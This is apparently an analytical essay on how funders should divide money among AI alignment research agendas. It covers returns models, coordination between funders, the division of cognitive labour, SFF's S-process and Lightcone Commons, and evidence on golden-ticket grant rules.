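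Returns probably diminish at different rates in different agendas, and those rates are changing. A small theoretical field soon runs short of qualified people to fund. If AI systems come to do much of the research, as Resolution expects, money can buy computing time, and returns should fall more slowly. That would be a reason to concentrate funding more.

### What a wrong guess costs

A funder can be quite wrong about the curve without wasting much money. The table shows how much of the $100m each split would waste if returns followed each curve. A waste of $5m means the best split could have done as much good with $95m.

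| Split (A/B/C) | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | $0 | $22m | everything |
| 78/20/2 | $12m | $0 | $11m |
| 60/30/10 | $23m | $5m | $0 |
| 33/33/33 | $44m | $28m | $18m |

The "everything" shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from the formula giving the first dollar infinite value. Even setting that result aside, the square-root split is the safest of the four. It never wastes more than about $12m, and no other split can bring the worst case much below $11m. A funder that has no idea which curve is right could reasonably start with that split, putting most of the money into its favourite, a meaningful amount into the runner-up and very little into the outsider.

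### When other funders are already paying

The calculation so far assumes that the funder is the only one. If others already spend $80m on A and nothing on B or C, the funder's $100m brings the total to $180m. With logarithmic returns, the ideal split of that total is $108m for A, $54m for B and $18m for C. Since A already has $80m, the funder gives $28m to A, $54m to B and $18m to C. It gives A about half as much as B, even though it still thinks A is twice as likely to be right.

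Square-root returns would imply a 61/35/4 split, and under constant returns the whole $100m would still go to A. A funder that assumes logarithmic returns should stop giving to A only when others spend $150m on it, or $360m if it assumes square-root returns. Funding from others is therefore a good reason to give an agenda less, but often not a good enough reason to give it nothing.

A small donor should usually concentrate on whatever it thinks the large funder undervalues most. Suppose a donor has $1m to give and a dominant funder has already divided $100m among agendas A, B and C as 60/30/10. If the donor agrees with the funder's credences and its logarithmic curve, the next dollar does equal good in each agenda, and it hardly matters where the $1m goes. But if the donor's credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the next dollar for C is, by the donor's estimate, three times as valuable as one for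 B and more than four times as valuable as one for A. The whole $1m should then go to C, as should anything up to $20m, which would bring C level with B. Karnofsky thought spreading made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* still says that smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

The large funder may react to the small donor's $1m for C, though. If it was aiming for a 60/30/10 split of all the money in the field, it will cut its own grant to C by $900,000 and move that money to A and B. The small donor will in effect have given $600,000 to A, $300,000 to B and $100,000 to C, as if it shared the large funder's credences. The small donor can avoid this by supporting work that the large funder would not have funded.

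Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation set up by Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient is recruiting donors, so it has an interest in saying this, but part of its explanation is that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some organisations and areas. A refusal from Coefficient is therefore weaker evidence against a project than it once was. In a forum discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*, one participant recalled that people could once assume that most of Coefficient's staff thought a rejected grant less cost-effective than the ones they recommended. A small donor who hears of a refusal should find out the reason for it.

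### Waiting for someone else to pay

Adjusting for other funders works well if everyone knows what the others will do. If nobody knows, each may hold back in the hope that another will pay. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose two funders both think a project is worth three times its cost, and either could pay for it alone. Counting the cost as 1, a funder that pays gains 3 − 1 = 2, while one that waits gains 3 if the other pays and nothing otherwise. If each pays with a probability of two thirds, waiting is also worth 2 on average, so neither has a reason to change its behaviour.

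At those odds, there is a one in nine chance that neither pays and a four in nine chance that both do, so a lot of money goes on duplication. Adding funders makes it more likely that nobody pays. With five, each pays only about a quarter of the time, and the project goes unfunded 25% of the time, although all five want it to happen. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) reports that grantmakers do sometimes fund the same organisation twice by accident, and that avoiding this takes effort on both sides.

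A conditional offer can discourage funders from waiting for others to give. When Lightcone Commons opened, Tallinn offered $10m on condition that other funders put in $10m, according to Manifund. Donors who might have waited for Tallinn then knew that doing so could lose the field his money too. The first round attracted far more than the condition required, though other donors might have joined without the condition. Funders can also agree in advance on the share each will pay, which is easier with a dozen funders than with hundreds.

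### How a scientific community should divide its labour

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with researchers instead of money. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts with eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. If every chemist backed whichever theory had slightly more support, they would all switch after one experiment moved the balance from 51–49 to 49–51. Each chemist would be acting reasonably, but nobody would be working on a theory with almost as much support. Kitcher also discusses continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had seemingly strong arguments that no force could move continents, and the field was better off because a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea.

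In his main model, a community wants to find the structure of a molecule and has two methods for doing so. Each method has a return function, which gives the chance that it finds the answer when n people use it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the chance of success rises as people are added. With N people in total, the best number to assign to the first method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

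With 100 researchers and success chances of 0.6 and 0.3, the formula assigns 57 people to the better method if k is 0.05, 85 if k is 0.01, and all 100 if k is 0.005. The faster a method approaches its limit, the stronger the case for spreading. On the same curve, if $20m realises 63% of an agenda's potential (a k of 0.05 per million dollars), the best split of the $100m is about 50/36/14, which is more even than the credences. A funder should therefore sometimes spread money more evenly than proportional spending would.

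Kitcher also asks how a community could reach a good split without anyone in charge. If every researcher picks the better method, they all end up on the same one. Researchers who want a prize divide themselves better, because a crowded method means more rivals for the credit. If both methods respond quickly to added researchers, about p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the community settles on the better method, or two thirds in this example. Selfish researchers can still get stuck when one person switching wouldn't be enough to get the neglected method going. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying for an entire team.

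Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this reasoning to defend the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that the custom divides labour efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes the first result will hold up, and that the custom discourages people from checking. The objection is serious for alignment because a second team that confirms that a safety method works may contribute as much as the team that found it.

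Both arguments depend on researchers knowing a lot. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier project and a harder one, where each could see what colleagues within a certain distance were doing. When researchers could see everyone, most worked on the harder project, which was the best arrangement for that many people. When they could see about half as far, most chose the easier one, and when they could see less than about a third as far, nobody worked on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg then let researchers disagree about how easy the projects were, and as many as 12% of them ended up on the wrong project.

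The simulation gives reason to doubt that a field will divide its money well without coordination, which strengthens the case for a funder that looks at the whole field before deciding what to support. Even rough surveys of alignment agendas and lists of funders help a funder do this.

Kitcher's models apply only partly to alignment. He assumes that the community will recognise a correct answer, that at most one method will work, and that everyone agrees on the odds of success. The first assumption is the most doubtful for alignment, where a method could pass every test on current models and fail on stronger ones. A funder could then spread its money well and have one agenda succeed without knowing which.

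In his model of choosing between theories, whether to divide a community also depends on time. The credences in two rival theories are q₁ and q₂, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. Having everyone on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and having everyone on the false one loses the same amount. Dividing the community and settling the question is worth u₂. Dividing is better when p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and a p of 0.5, settling the question must be worth more than 40% as much as having been right from the start. It is worth much less than that if transformative AI arrives before anyone can act on the answer. A funder that expects transformative AI within three years therefore has some reason to back its favourite agenda more heavily, unless its credences are almost equal.

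### Rules for disagreements that averaging can't settle

All of these calculations need a single set of credences. In some disagreements, the people involved don't arrive at one because they have different values or don't accept each other's ways of weighing evidence. A funder can then give each side a budget to spend as it likes.

Open Philanthropy adopted a version of this called worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping farm animals or preventing catastrophes. Karnofsky gave an example with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If giving a worldview ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one achieves 10 units, while spreading the money evenly achieves 14, with 5 from the best and 1 from each of the other nine. He also imagined people with different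 values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They would probably agree that the rich person should put some money into everyone's cause, since under his assumption this would roughly halve the good done for the rich person's own cause but help the others enormously.

Coefficient Giving now justifies spreading its money mainly with a different argument, that worldviews such as concern for animals and concern for the far future can't be compared on a common scale. It divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview and says it has no precise formula. All alignment research falls within one of its four worldviews, the one about global catastrophic risk, so the method wasn't meant for choosing between alignment agendas. The argument about a common scale doesn't apply well to that choice either, because supporters of agent foundations and of AI control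 mostly want the same outcome and disagree about facts. The arguments that do apply are diminishing returns and the value of keeping staff and teams in place in case the funder's credences change.

In the $100m example, giving each camp a budget in proportion to the funder's credence in it produces a 60/30/10 split, whatever the shape of returns. This split is the best one if returns are logarithmic, but it costs $23m if they are constant (see the table above).

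Once the camps have budgets, they may gain by bargaining. Suppose there is a fourth project, D, such as a software tool that supporters of A and B both need, and each camp thinks a dollar for D does 60% as much good as a dollar for its own agenda. Neither would pay for D alone. Under constant returns, if each camp puts in $30m, A's supporters get 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 units of good by their own estimate, up from 60, and B's get 36, up from 30. Both gain because each camp's contribution is matched by the other's, so with equal contributions each camp must think a dollar for D does more than half as much good as a dollar for its own agenda. Camps that see no value in anything the others like can't make such a deal.

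The camps could still trade over time. A camp that thinks the next two years are decisive could borrow from one whose theory will take ten years to develop, and repay with interest if the world is still much the same in 2029. Such a loan would be hard to enforce between separate foundations, because the borrower might have no money left by then or might face a new emergency it considers more important than repaying. A single funder that holds both budgets can move the money back.

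Another option is to choose the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a split achieves and what the best split would have achieved had the funder known the truth. Under constant returns, a funder that gave A $60m has a regret of 40 if A turns out to be right, and one that gave C $10m has a regret of 90 if C is right. Here equal thirds minimises the largest regret, whatever the funder's credences.

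This caution is expensive, as the last row of the table shows. The split also depends on how someone drew up the list, since C's supporters could raise their share from a third to a half by describing their agenda as two. Multiplying each regret by its credence prevents some of this and gives 67/33/0 under constant returns. The unweighted rule makes more sense where a funder has no credences, as may be the case for the shape of returns. Choosing 78/20/2 because it never wastes more than $12m was an informal use of the same idea.

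### The case for concentration

So far we have assumed that each agenda's first dollar is at least as useful as its later ones. In practice a small grant can achieve almost nothing, because a laboratory needs several people, equipment and a few years before it produces anything. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped return function, in which extra people add little until they reach a critical mass, then a lot, and then little again. He finds that everyone should join the better method if it takes the entire workforce or more to realise one method's potential.

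If each agenda in the example followed this curve and needed the full $100m to reach its potential, putting everything into A would give a 60% chance of success. The 60/30/10 split would give about 46%, almost all of it from A. If each agenda needed only $30m, the funder could fully fund all three and have $10m left over.

Smaller minimums are more common, and the funder can handle them one at a time. The square-root split gives C about $2m. If the smallest useful team for C costs $5m, the funder can either round up or drop C. Rounding up is better until the minimum reaches about $8.5m, above which the funder should divide all the money between A and B. Minimums differ a lot between agendas, since one mathematician can make progress with a salary and a computer, while some experiments need a team of engineers. A funder that applies the same minimum to every agenda will tend to exclude work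 that could have been done with less money.

Each agenda also takes up the funder's time. Karnofsky found that a cause benefited hugely from having one full-time member of staff, plus one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback. If agendas need anything similar, a foundation with four grantmakers can't judge eleven of them well, and spreading its money across them all will mean funding some proposals that nobody on the staff understands. Researchers are also slower to move than money. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses training and recruitment. A budget of $18m for C would do little in its first year if only a dozen people in the world can do the work.

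Some agendas are useful only in combination, as UK AISI's theorems and evaluations may be. If a plan needs both, its chance of success is the product of their chances. Suppose each chance grows with the square root of its budget. The funder's credences in the two agendas then only scale that product by a constant, so the agendas should get equal money even if one is far more likely to work. The funder should treat the pair as a single agenda when comparing it with others. This means spending more evenly within the pair and probably cutting work outside it.

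Spreading money widely also loses value when some of it goes to work the funder thinks is less valuable. In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example with $200,000 and five proposals, each able to use up to $100,000, whose value per dollar ranges from 10 down to 1. Funding the best two in full produces the most value. An equal split loses 42% of that value, and a split designed to help the worst-off proposal loses 66%. They recommend a compromise based on how much each proposal adds to the best achievable total, averaged over every order in which the proposals could be added. It loses 28%, but it avoids funding one proposal in full while a nearly identical one gets nothing. That may matter to a public agency that owes applicants equal treatment, but a private funder whose only aim is to reduce risk has less reason to accept the loss. The example assumes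 that each proposal's value rises in proportion to its funding up to the limit, and the loss would be smaller if returns diminished earlier.

A project that speeds up dangerous capabilities can have negative expected value, and if it does, no rule for spreading money should give it a share. Separate budgets make it more likely that such a project gets funded. Lewars favours having more large funders, but accepts that when several can act alone, only the most optimistic one has to approve a harmful project. If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. He proposes a handful of big funders who compare notes, because a lone funder also makes mistakes and has no peer to correct them. Camps inside a single foundation could do the same by keeping separate budgets but letting any camp object to a project on grounds of harm.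 Objecting that a project is merely useless shouldn't count, or the largest camp could veto everything it disagrees with.

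## Combining the judgements of evaluators who disagree

After a funder has decided roughly how much each agenda gets, it still has to choose projects. Evaluators who disagree about agendas usually disagree about projects too. Suppose a funder has $3m and four projects that cost $1m each. One project, F, is foundational and the other three are empirical. Three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Carla, score each project out of ten.

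| Project | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| E1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| E2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| E3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If the funder averages the scores, it pays for E1, E2 and E3. If it gives each evaluator $1m to spend, Ana chooses F, Ben chooses E1 and Carla chooses E2. E3 gets nothing, although nobody thought it was bad.

The funder could also let one reviewer's support be enough to fund a project. The usual way to do this is a golden ticket, which lets a reviewer secure funding for one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. If only Ana uses her ticket, on F, and the averages decide the other $2m, the funder pays for F, E1 and E2, as it does with equal budgets. The two rules differ more in larger rounds. With $30m and forty projects to choose from, Ana could secure one grant with her ticket, but she could choose ten projects with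 an equal share of the money.

Averaging makes sense if the scores are three equally good guesses at the same quantity. F is worth 10 if Ana is right and 1 if Ben and Carla are, so it beats E3 only if the funder's credence that Ana is right is above 44%. Averaging sets that credence at a third. A funder might reasonably put it above 44% if Ana is the only one of the three who can follow the mathematics, and well below a third if she is a close colleague of the applicant.

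Averaging also rewards tactical scoring. If Ana lowers her score for E3 from 5 to 1, E3's average drops to 3.7 and F is funded instead. She has no reason to do this if she has her own budget, because her low score can't stop Ben or Carla from funding E3. However, equal budgets make the choice of evaluators matter more. If the funder replaced Ana with someone who agreed with Ben about everything, averaging would select the same three projects as before, but equal budgets would move $1m from F to E3.

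### How the S-process works

The S-process, short for "simulation process", is a more elaborate way of giving evaluators their own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the fund (SFF) used it that year. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they rate, showing the value of each additional dollar the applicant receives. Ana's curve for F might start at 10 and fall to zero at $1.5m. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much good it expects from each additional dollar that evaluator directs. During the round, the evaluators discuss their differences and redraw their curves, and the funder can adjust its own.

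The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software to turn its evaluators' judgements into grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in four SFF rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the evaluators in effect take turns, each giving the next dollar to the project where they think it would do the most good. If others have already funded most of what one evaluator's favourite project can use, she values another dollar there less, and her money goes elsewhere. The funder can make final adjustments and add grants that the process didn't recommend.

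This solves some of the problems in the simple example. An evaluator who marks generously gets no extra influence, because the software compares each evaluator's values only with that evaluator's other values. But SFF's software has not allowed a curve to rise, so an evaluator can't easily say that a new laboratory would be useless with $1m and excellent with $5m.

SFF says its system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them like. Evaluators can publicly dissociate themselves from a recommendation, but this doesn't block it. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators dissociated themselves from the recommendation.

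The curves' accuracy depends on how well evaluators understand them. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in the 2026 round, reports that an experienced colleague's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7m. The colleague changed some of the curves after the critic objected. Another evaluator, who thought he might be that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the critique. The critic thought subtler errors were common, especially for matching pledges, where SFF pays only if an applicant raises money elsewhere.

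He also complained that evaluators paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last and whether Good Ventures would fund the applicant anyway, partly because the software didn't highlight either. This is a serious fault in a system built on marginal values, because a marginal value curve that ignores $5m about to arrive from Coefficient Giving starts far too high.

Evaluators also have little time. SFF told them in 2026 to expect about 30 hours of work, asked them to skim some 200 applications and required them to form an opinion on at least 50. Even without meetings or skimming, that would leave 36 minutes for each opinion. The critic thinks he read no application in full. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied that evaluators had tools for dividing up the applications and that, apart from the extra skimming, the workload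 was the same as in 2025. Zvi considered the specific criticisms valid and has sometimes spent several times the suggested 30 hours, but he still views the process favourably. With so little time, evaluators probably rely heavily on what they already know about an applicant, which puts an unknown theorist at a disadvantage.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opens a similar process to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind it, Lightcone Infrastructure, describes the rules in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Lightcone Infrastructure also helped develop SFF's software. Each evaluator submits a funding order. An order might fund project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until a dollar for Gamma would do as much good. A funder can submit an order for projects, evaluators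 or a mixture. Lightcone Commons has since settled its first round and published a report on it.

When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $2m and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $1m and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000, so the second pays more because it was willing to give more, despite having half the money.

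When funders split the bill for projects they both support, each has a reason to hide its preferences. Suppose two funders have $1m each and both rank project P first, but one ranks Q second and the other ranks R second. P needs $1m. If both are honest, each pays half of P and has $500,000 left for its second choice. If Q's supporter leaves P off its list, the other funder pays for all of P, Q gets $1m and R gets nothing. Each funder would therefore rather wait for the other to pay for P, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

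Habryka relies mostly on openness to prevent gaming. By default, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order. If one funder changes its budget or order at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own final allocation. Zvi thinks people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious. That seems right for a dozen funders who expect to meet again in the next round, but it would be harder to rely on among hundreds of donors, some of whom might take part only once.

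Habryka gives funders and evaluators no way to block each other's grants. In the opening example, F would get money as long as one funder trusted Ana enough. Evaluators can also limit themselves to subjects they know, so Ana could assess theory and ignore the other applications. SFF, by contrast, expects its evaluators to familiarise themselves with every application.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $5m earns $100,000. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, argues that evaluators who compete for funders' trust have an incentive to tell funders what they want to hear and to recommend what they already like. Habryka replied that the staff of an ordinary foundation share a reputation and tend to protect one another, while rival evaluators criticise each other's work. This competition probably helps a funder catch weak projects.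 It does less to help an agenda the funder finds unappealing, because an evaluator who champions it risks losing influence and income.

A system with temporary evaluators also has trouble creating projects that nobody has proposed. In the discussion of the same post, one reader pointed out that a foundation can decide what it wants and then look for people to do it, while an evaluator hired for three months can't promise them money. Another, who had tried this kind of grantmaking, said that each such grant takes at least days of work, and often weeks or months, and that this work is easily wasted without a reliable budget. They cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by recruiting people and building institutions. A small theoretical agenda may need similar recruiting and institution-building before it has enough applicants for any voting rule to matter.

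### What the 2025 grants reveal

SFF had twelve evaluators in 2025, six on its Main Track and three each on its Freedom and Fairness tracks. It also created a "synthetic mean", a simulated evaluator whose curves were the equally weighted average of the twelve evaluators' curves. The synthetic mean directed $3.58m of the $34.33m that SFF recommended, so the results allow a rough comparison between averaging evaluators' judgements and giving evaluators separate budgets.

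| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 | $593,000 |

MIRI, co-founded by the early alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, got 97% of its recommendation from the three Freedom Track evaluators. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got 74% of its recommendation from the synthetic mean. At first sight, MIRI looks like project F, which one person loved but which would be rejected if judgements were averaged. FAR AI seems closer to a project that most people liked but hardly anyone put first.

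But the synthetic mean may have given MIRI nothing because other evaluators filled MIRI's budget first, so the zero doesn't prove that the average evaluator thought little of MIRI. Suppose that, on the averaged curves, FAR AI's first dollar was worth 9 and MIRI's was worth 8, and that both values fell in a straight line to zero at $2m. The synthetic mean would fund FAR AI first. If the Freedom Track evaluators meanwhile gave MIRI $1.5m, the averaged value of MIRI's next dollar would fall to 2. If they did so quickly enough, the synthetic mean would give MIRI nothing, even though the two organisations started with almost equal values.

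The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a later simulation with larger budgets. An extra $5m would have brought MIRI another $30,000 and FAR AI another $250,000, while an extra $15m would have brought them $160,000 and $610,000. So at least one evaluator still saw some value in giving MIRI more than $1.6m, but FAR AI had more room for extra money. Both explanations of the zero fit these figures, because the extra money came through evaluators whose views differed and SFF reported only the totals. The averaged value of MIRI's first dollar would show which explanation is right. Evaluators are free to publish their own curves, and if enough of them did, they could calculate that average.

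A conflict of interest also complicates the comparison between MIRI and FAR AI. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the six Main Track evaluators, and SFF's evaluators vote on whether a colleague with a conflict should stand aside. If Soares stood aside, the Main Track's $46,000 came from at most five evaluators.

Most of the money in each recommendation was also a matching pledge. SFF's algorithm raised the ratings of applicants who accepted these pledges, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. MIRI had to raise $1 for each dollar of its $1,392,000 pledge. FAR AI had to raise $4 for each dollar of its $719,000 pledge, or about $2.9m in all, so its rating probably got the larger boost.

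Averaging evidently doesn't always crowd out foundational research. Four recipients work on agent foundations or closely related theory: the Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the Agent Foundations Field Network. Together they got about 7% of the money allocated by the synthetic mean and about 3% of the money allocated by the human evaluators. The sums are small, and four recipients are too few to establish a rule. F loses in the opening example because Ben and Carla see almost no value in it. If each of them had given it a 4, it would have tied with E2.

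### The 2026 round and the dispute over it

The total nearly doubled in 2026, with Moskovitz's money added to Tallinn's. The table compares how much money each group of evaluators directed in the two years. The 2026 totals are from Manifund.

| Who directed the money | Evaluators | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $14.97m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $13.99m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1.80m | $8.02m |
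| Synthetic mean | – | $3.58m | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $34.33m | $63.13m |

The Main Track's total was within the $10m to $20m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected. The Freedom Track far exceeded expectations but had only three evaluators, who therefore controlled half of the round. They directed an average of $10.4m each, compared with $2.2m for each Main Track evaluator.

The track names are a poor guide to what the money was for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that evaluators in 2025 often supported applications from outside their own track. Only $1.11m went to applications that targeted freedom alone, and more than half of the total went to applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness. The figures in effect measure how much the funders trusted particular people. A funder that uses the S-process across several agendas should therefore expect the split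 to depend on whom it trusts, unless it sets limits for each agenda beforehand.

The 2026 round also led to a dispute over who could refuse a grant. SFC can decline to process a grant even when evaluators recommend it. In September 2026 its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in a statement quoted by Manifund that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". He also admitted that SFC had not facilitated some recommended applications. SFC said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

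Part of the confusion was about an advisory panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC invited outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants in this round and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later said that this was a mistake, for which Ashkie took responsibility, and that the panel had only ever been advisory. SFC expects to consult the panel again, and more often if AI-related events become more chaotic.

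Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF had recommended money for at least three of these in 2025. SFC chose organisations that work in the same area as the proposed grants because they know the area, but some also compete with the applicants for money. SFC typically tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but it doesn't reveal who gave which. This anonymity encourages frankness, but it also means evaluators can't tell whether an objection came from a disinterested expert or a rival.

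The funders also refused a grant after the announcement. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation to Wentworth, citing public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. So both SFC and the funders can veto a grant in the S-process, although no evaluator can. They are entitled to, since it is their organisation and their money. But applicants had already waited five months for a decision, and SFC could have spared some of them the trouble of applying by publishing its grounds for refusal before applications opened.

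### Do golden tickets pick better work?

Golden tickets and the S-process both assume that a lone enthusiast may know something that averaging the scores would discard. If the enthusiast's high score is mostly error, averaging is better because it cancels out errors.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this with papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The rejected papers matter because a golden ticket only affects proposals that would otherwise fail, and studies of funded grants leave most of those out. Rejected proposals that a reviewer wanted to fund are also common. In one set of 239 unfunded Swiss proposals, 22% had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, the score below which a funder stops making grants.

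Wang started with 21,857 submissions from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 because reviewers that year could give only four different scores. Of these, 10,625 were rejected papers with at least two scores. He then supposed that the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, about 686 extra papers in all, and asked which rejected papers different rules would have chosen. He measured success by citations in the two years after the conference, as a percentile among all submissions from the same year.

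The rule meant to capture a golden ticket ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores. In the opening example, the gap is 9 for F, 1 for E1 and E2, and 0 for E3. Wang removed the part of the gap that could be predicted from the panel's average and the number of reviewers, leaving only the unusual support. The table compares each rule with a lottery among the rejected papers.

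| Rule | Citation percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel average | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Unusually strong support from one reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Ranking by the panel average did better than selecting on one reviewer's support by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Its advantage over a lottery was larger when places were scarce, rising to 10.69 points when the extra places were 1% of the number accepted.

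The lone supporter's papers did about as well as papers drawn at random. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero, and here the interval ran from −3.30 to 0.63. When the number of places was 5% of the number accepted, the interval was too wide to meet this test. He chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which weakens the claim of equivalence a little but doesn't affect the finding that the panel average did better.

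Wang reached the same conclusion with a second test, which paired rejected papers that had the same year, average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the one with a supporter did 0.17 points better, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. Picking papers by their highest score worked well only because those papers tended to have high averages too, and the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

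Wang simulated the tickets, and reviewers with real ones might choose better. He could find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. He also couldn't follow a reviewer from one paper to another, so a high score from a generous reviewer counted as much as one from a severe reviewer. A reviewer with only one real ticket has to decide which of several favourites deserves it, and may know things that a score doesn't convey. They would probably choose the rejected proposal they had scored highest. This is closer to the highest-score rule than to the rule based on gaps, so real tickets might well beat a lottery. Even then, the funder could do about as well by paying for the proposals that narrowly missed funding.

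Some evidence from grants suggests that funding the runners-up works. Wang describes how a US stimulus law let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that had missed its usual funding cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 projects above the cutoff. The institute doesn't seem to have done obviously worse by going further down its list, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

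Individual discretion looks somewhat better in real use. At ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, programme directors read the reviews but choose projects without a panel vote. Goldstein and Kearney, whose 2024 study Wang summarises, found that directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed and those that reviewers called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. But the study didn't compare the directors' choices with what a panel average or a lottery would have selected for the same money.

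The Villum Experiment, a programme of the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, has come closest to a real golden ticket. Since 2017 it has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal per round. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed its grantees about risk, but that can't show whether the guaranteed proposals turned out better than those the panel would have chosen. Villum Fonden could find out by following its rejected applicants. The US National Science Foundation has proposed golden-ticket trials in its 2027 budget request, and could plan for this comparison from the start.

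An SFF evaluator is more like an ARPA-E director than a reviewer with a golden ticket, because the evaluator directs a whole portfolio, can talk to applicants and has to persuade a funder that their judgement is good. Wang's results are therefore stronger evidence against adding a golden ticket to an ordinary panel than against the S-process.

### Whether citations can settle a dispute between agendas

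Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, which is a reasonable rough test of quality within an agenda whose members can tell good work from bad. They are a poor way to compare agendas, because far more researchers might cite a paper on red-teaming than one on agent foundations. If reviewers of alignment proposals preferred red-teaming, and the red-teaming papers later received more citations, this would mostly confirm that many people work on red-teaming.

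Wang's comparison may be partly circular in the same way. ICLR reviewers belong to the same field as the researchers who later decide what to cite. A panel's average score and a paper's citation count both estimate the field's taste, so the score should predict the count even if the field is wrong about what matters. Neither measure could reveal the problem that worries Wentworth, because both depend on what the typical researcher finds convincing.

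Averages can also hide rare successes. Wang notes that his results concern average citations and don't establish how the rules perform at the extreme. Suppose one in fifty of the lone supporters' choices rose from the 40th percentile to the very top. The average would increase by only 1.2 points, well inside his five-point margin. Percentiles also don't show how large a success is, since a paper that founds a new field and one that is merely popular that year can both land in the top 1%. Foundational alignment research is largely a bet on rare successes like founding a field, so a null result on average citations isn't a good reason for a funder to stop making such bets.

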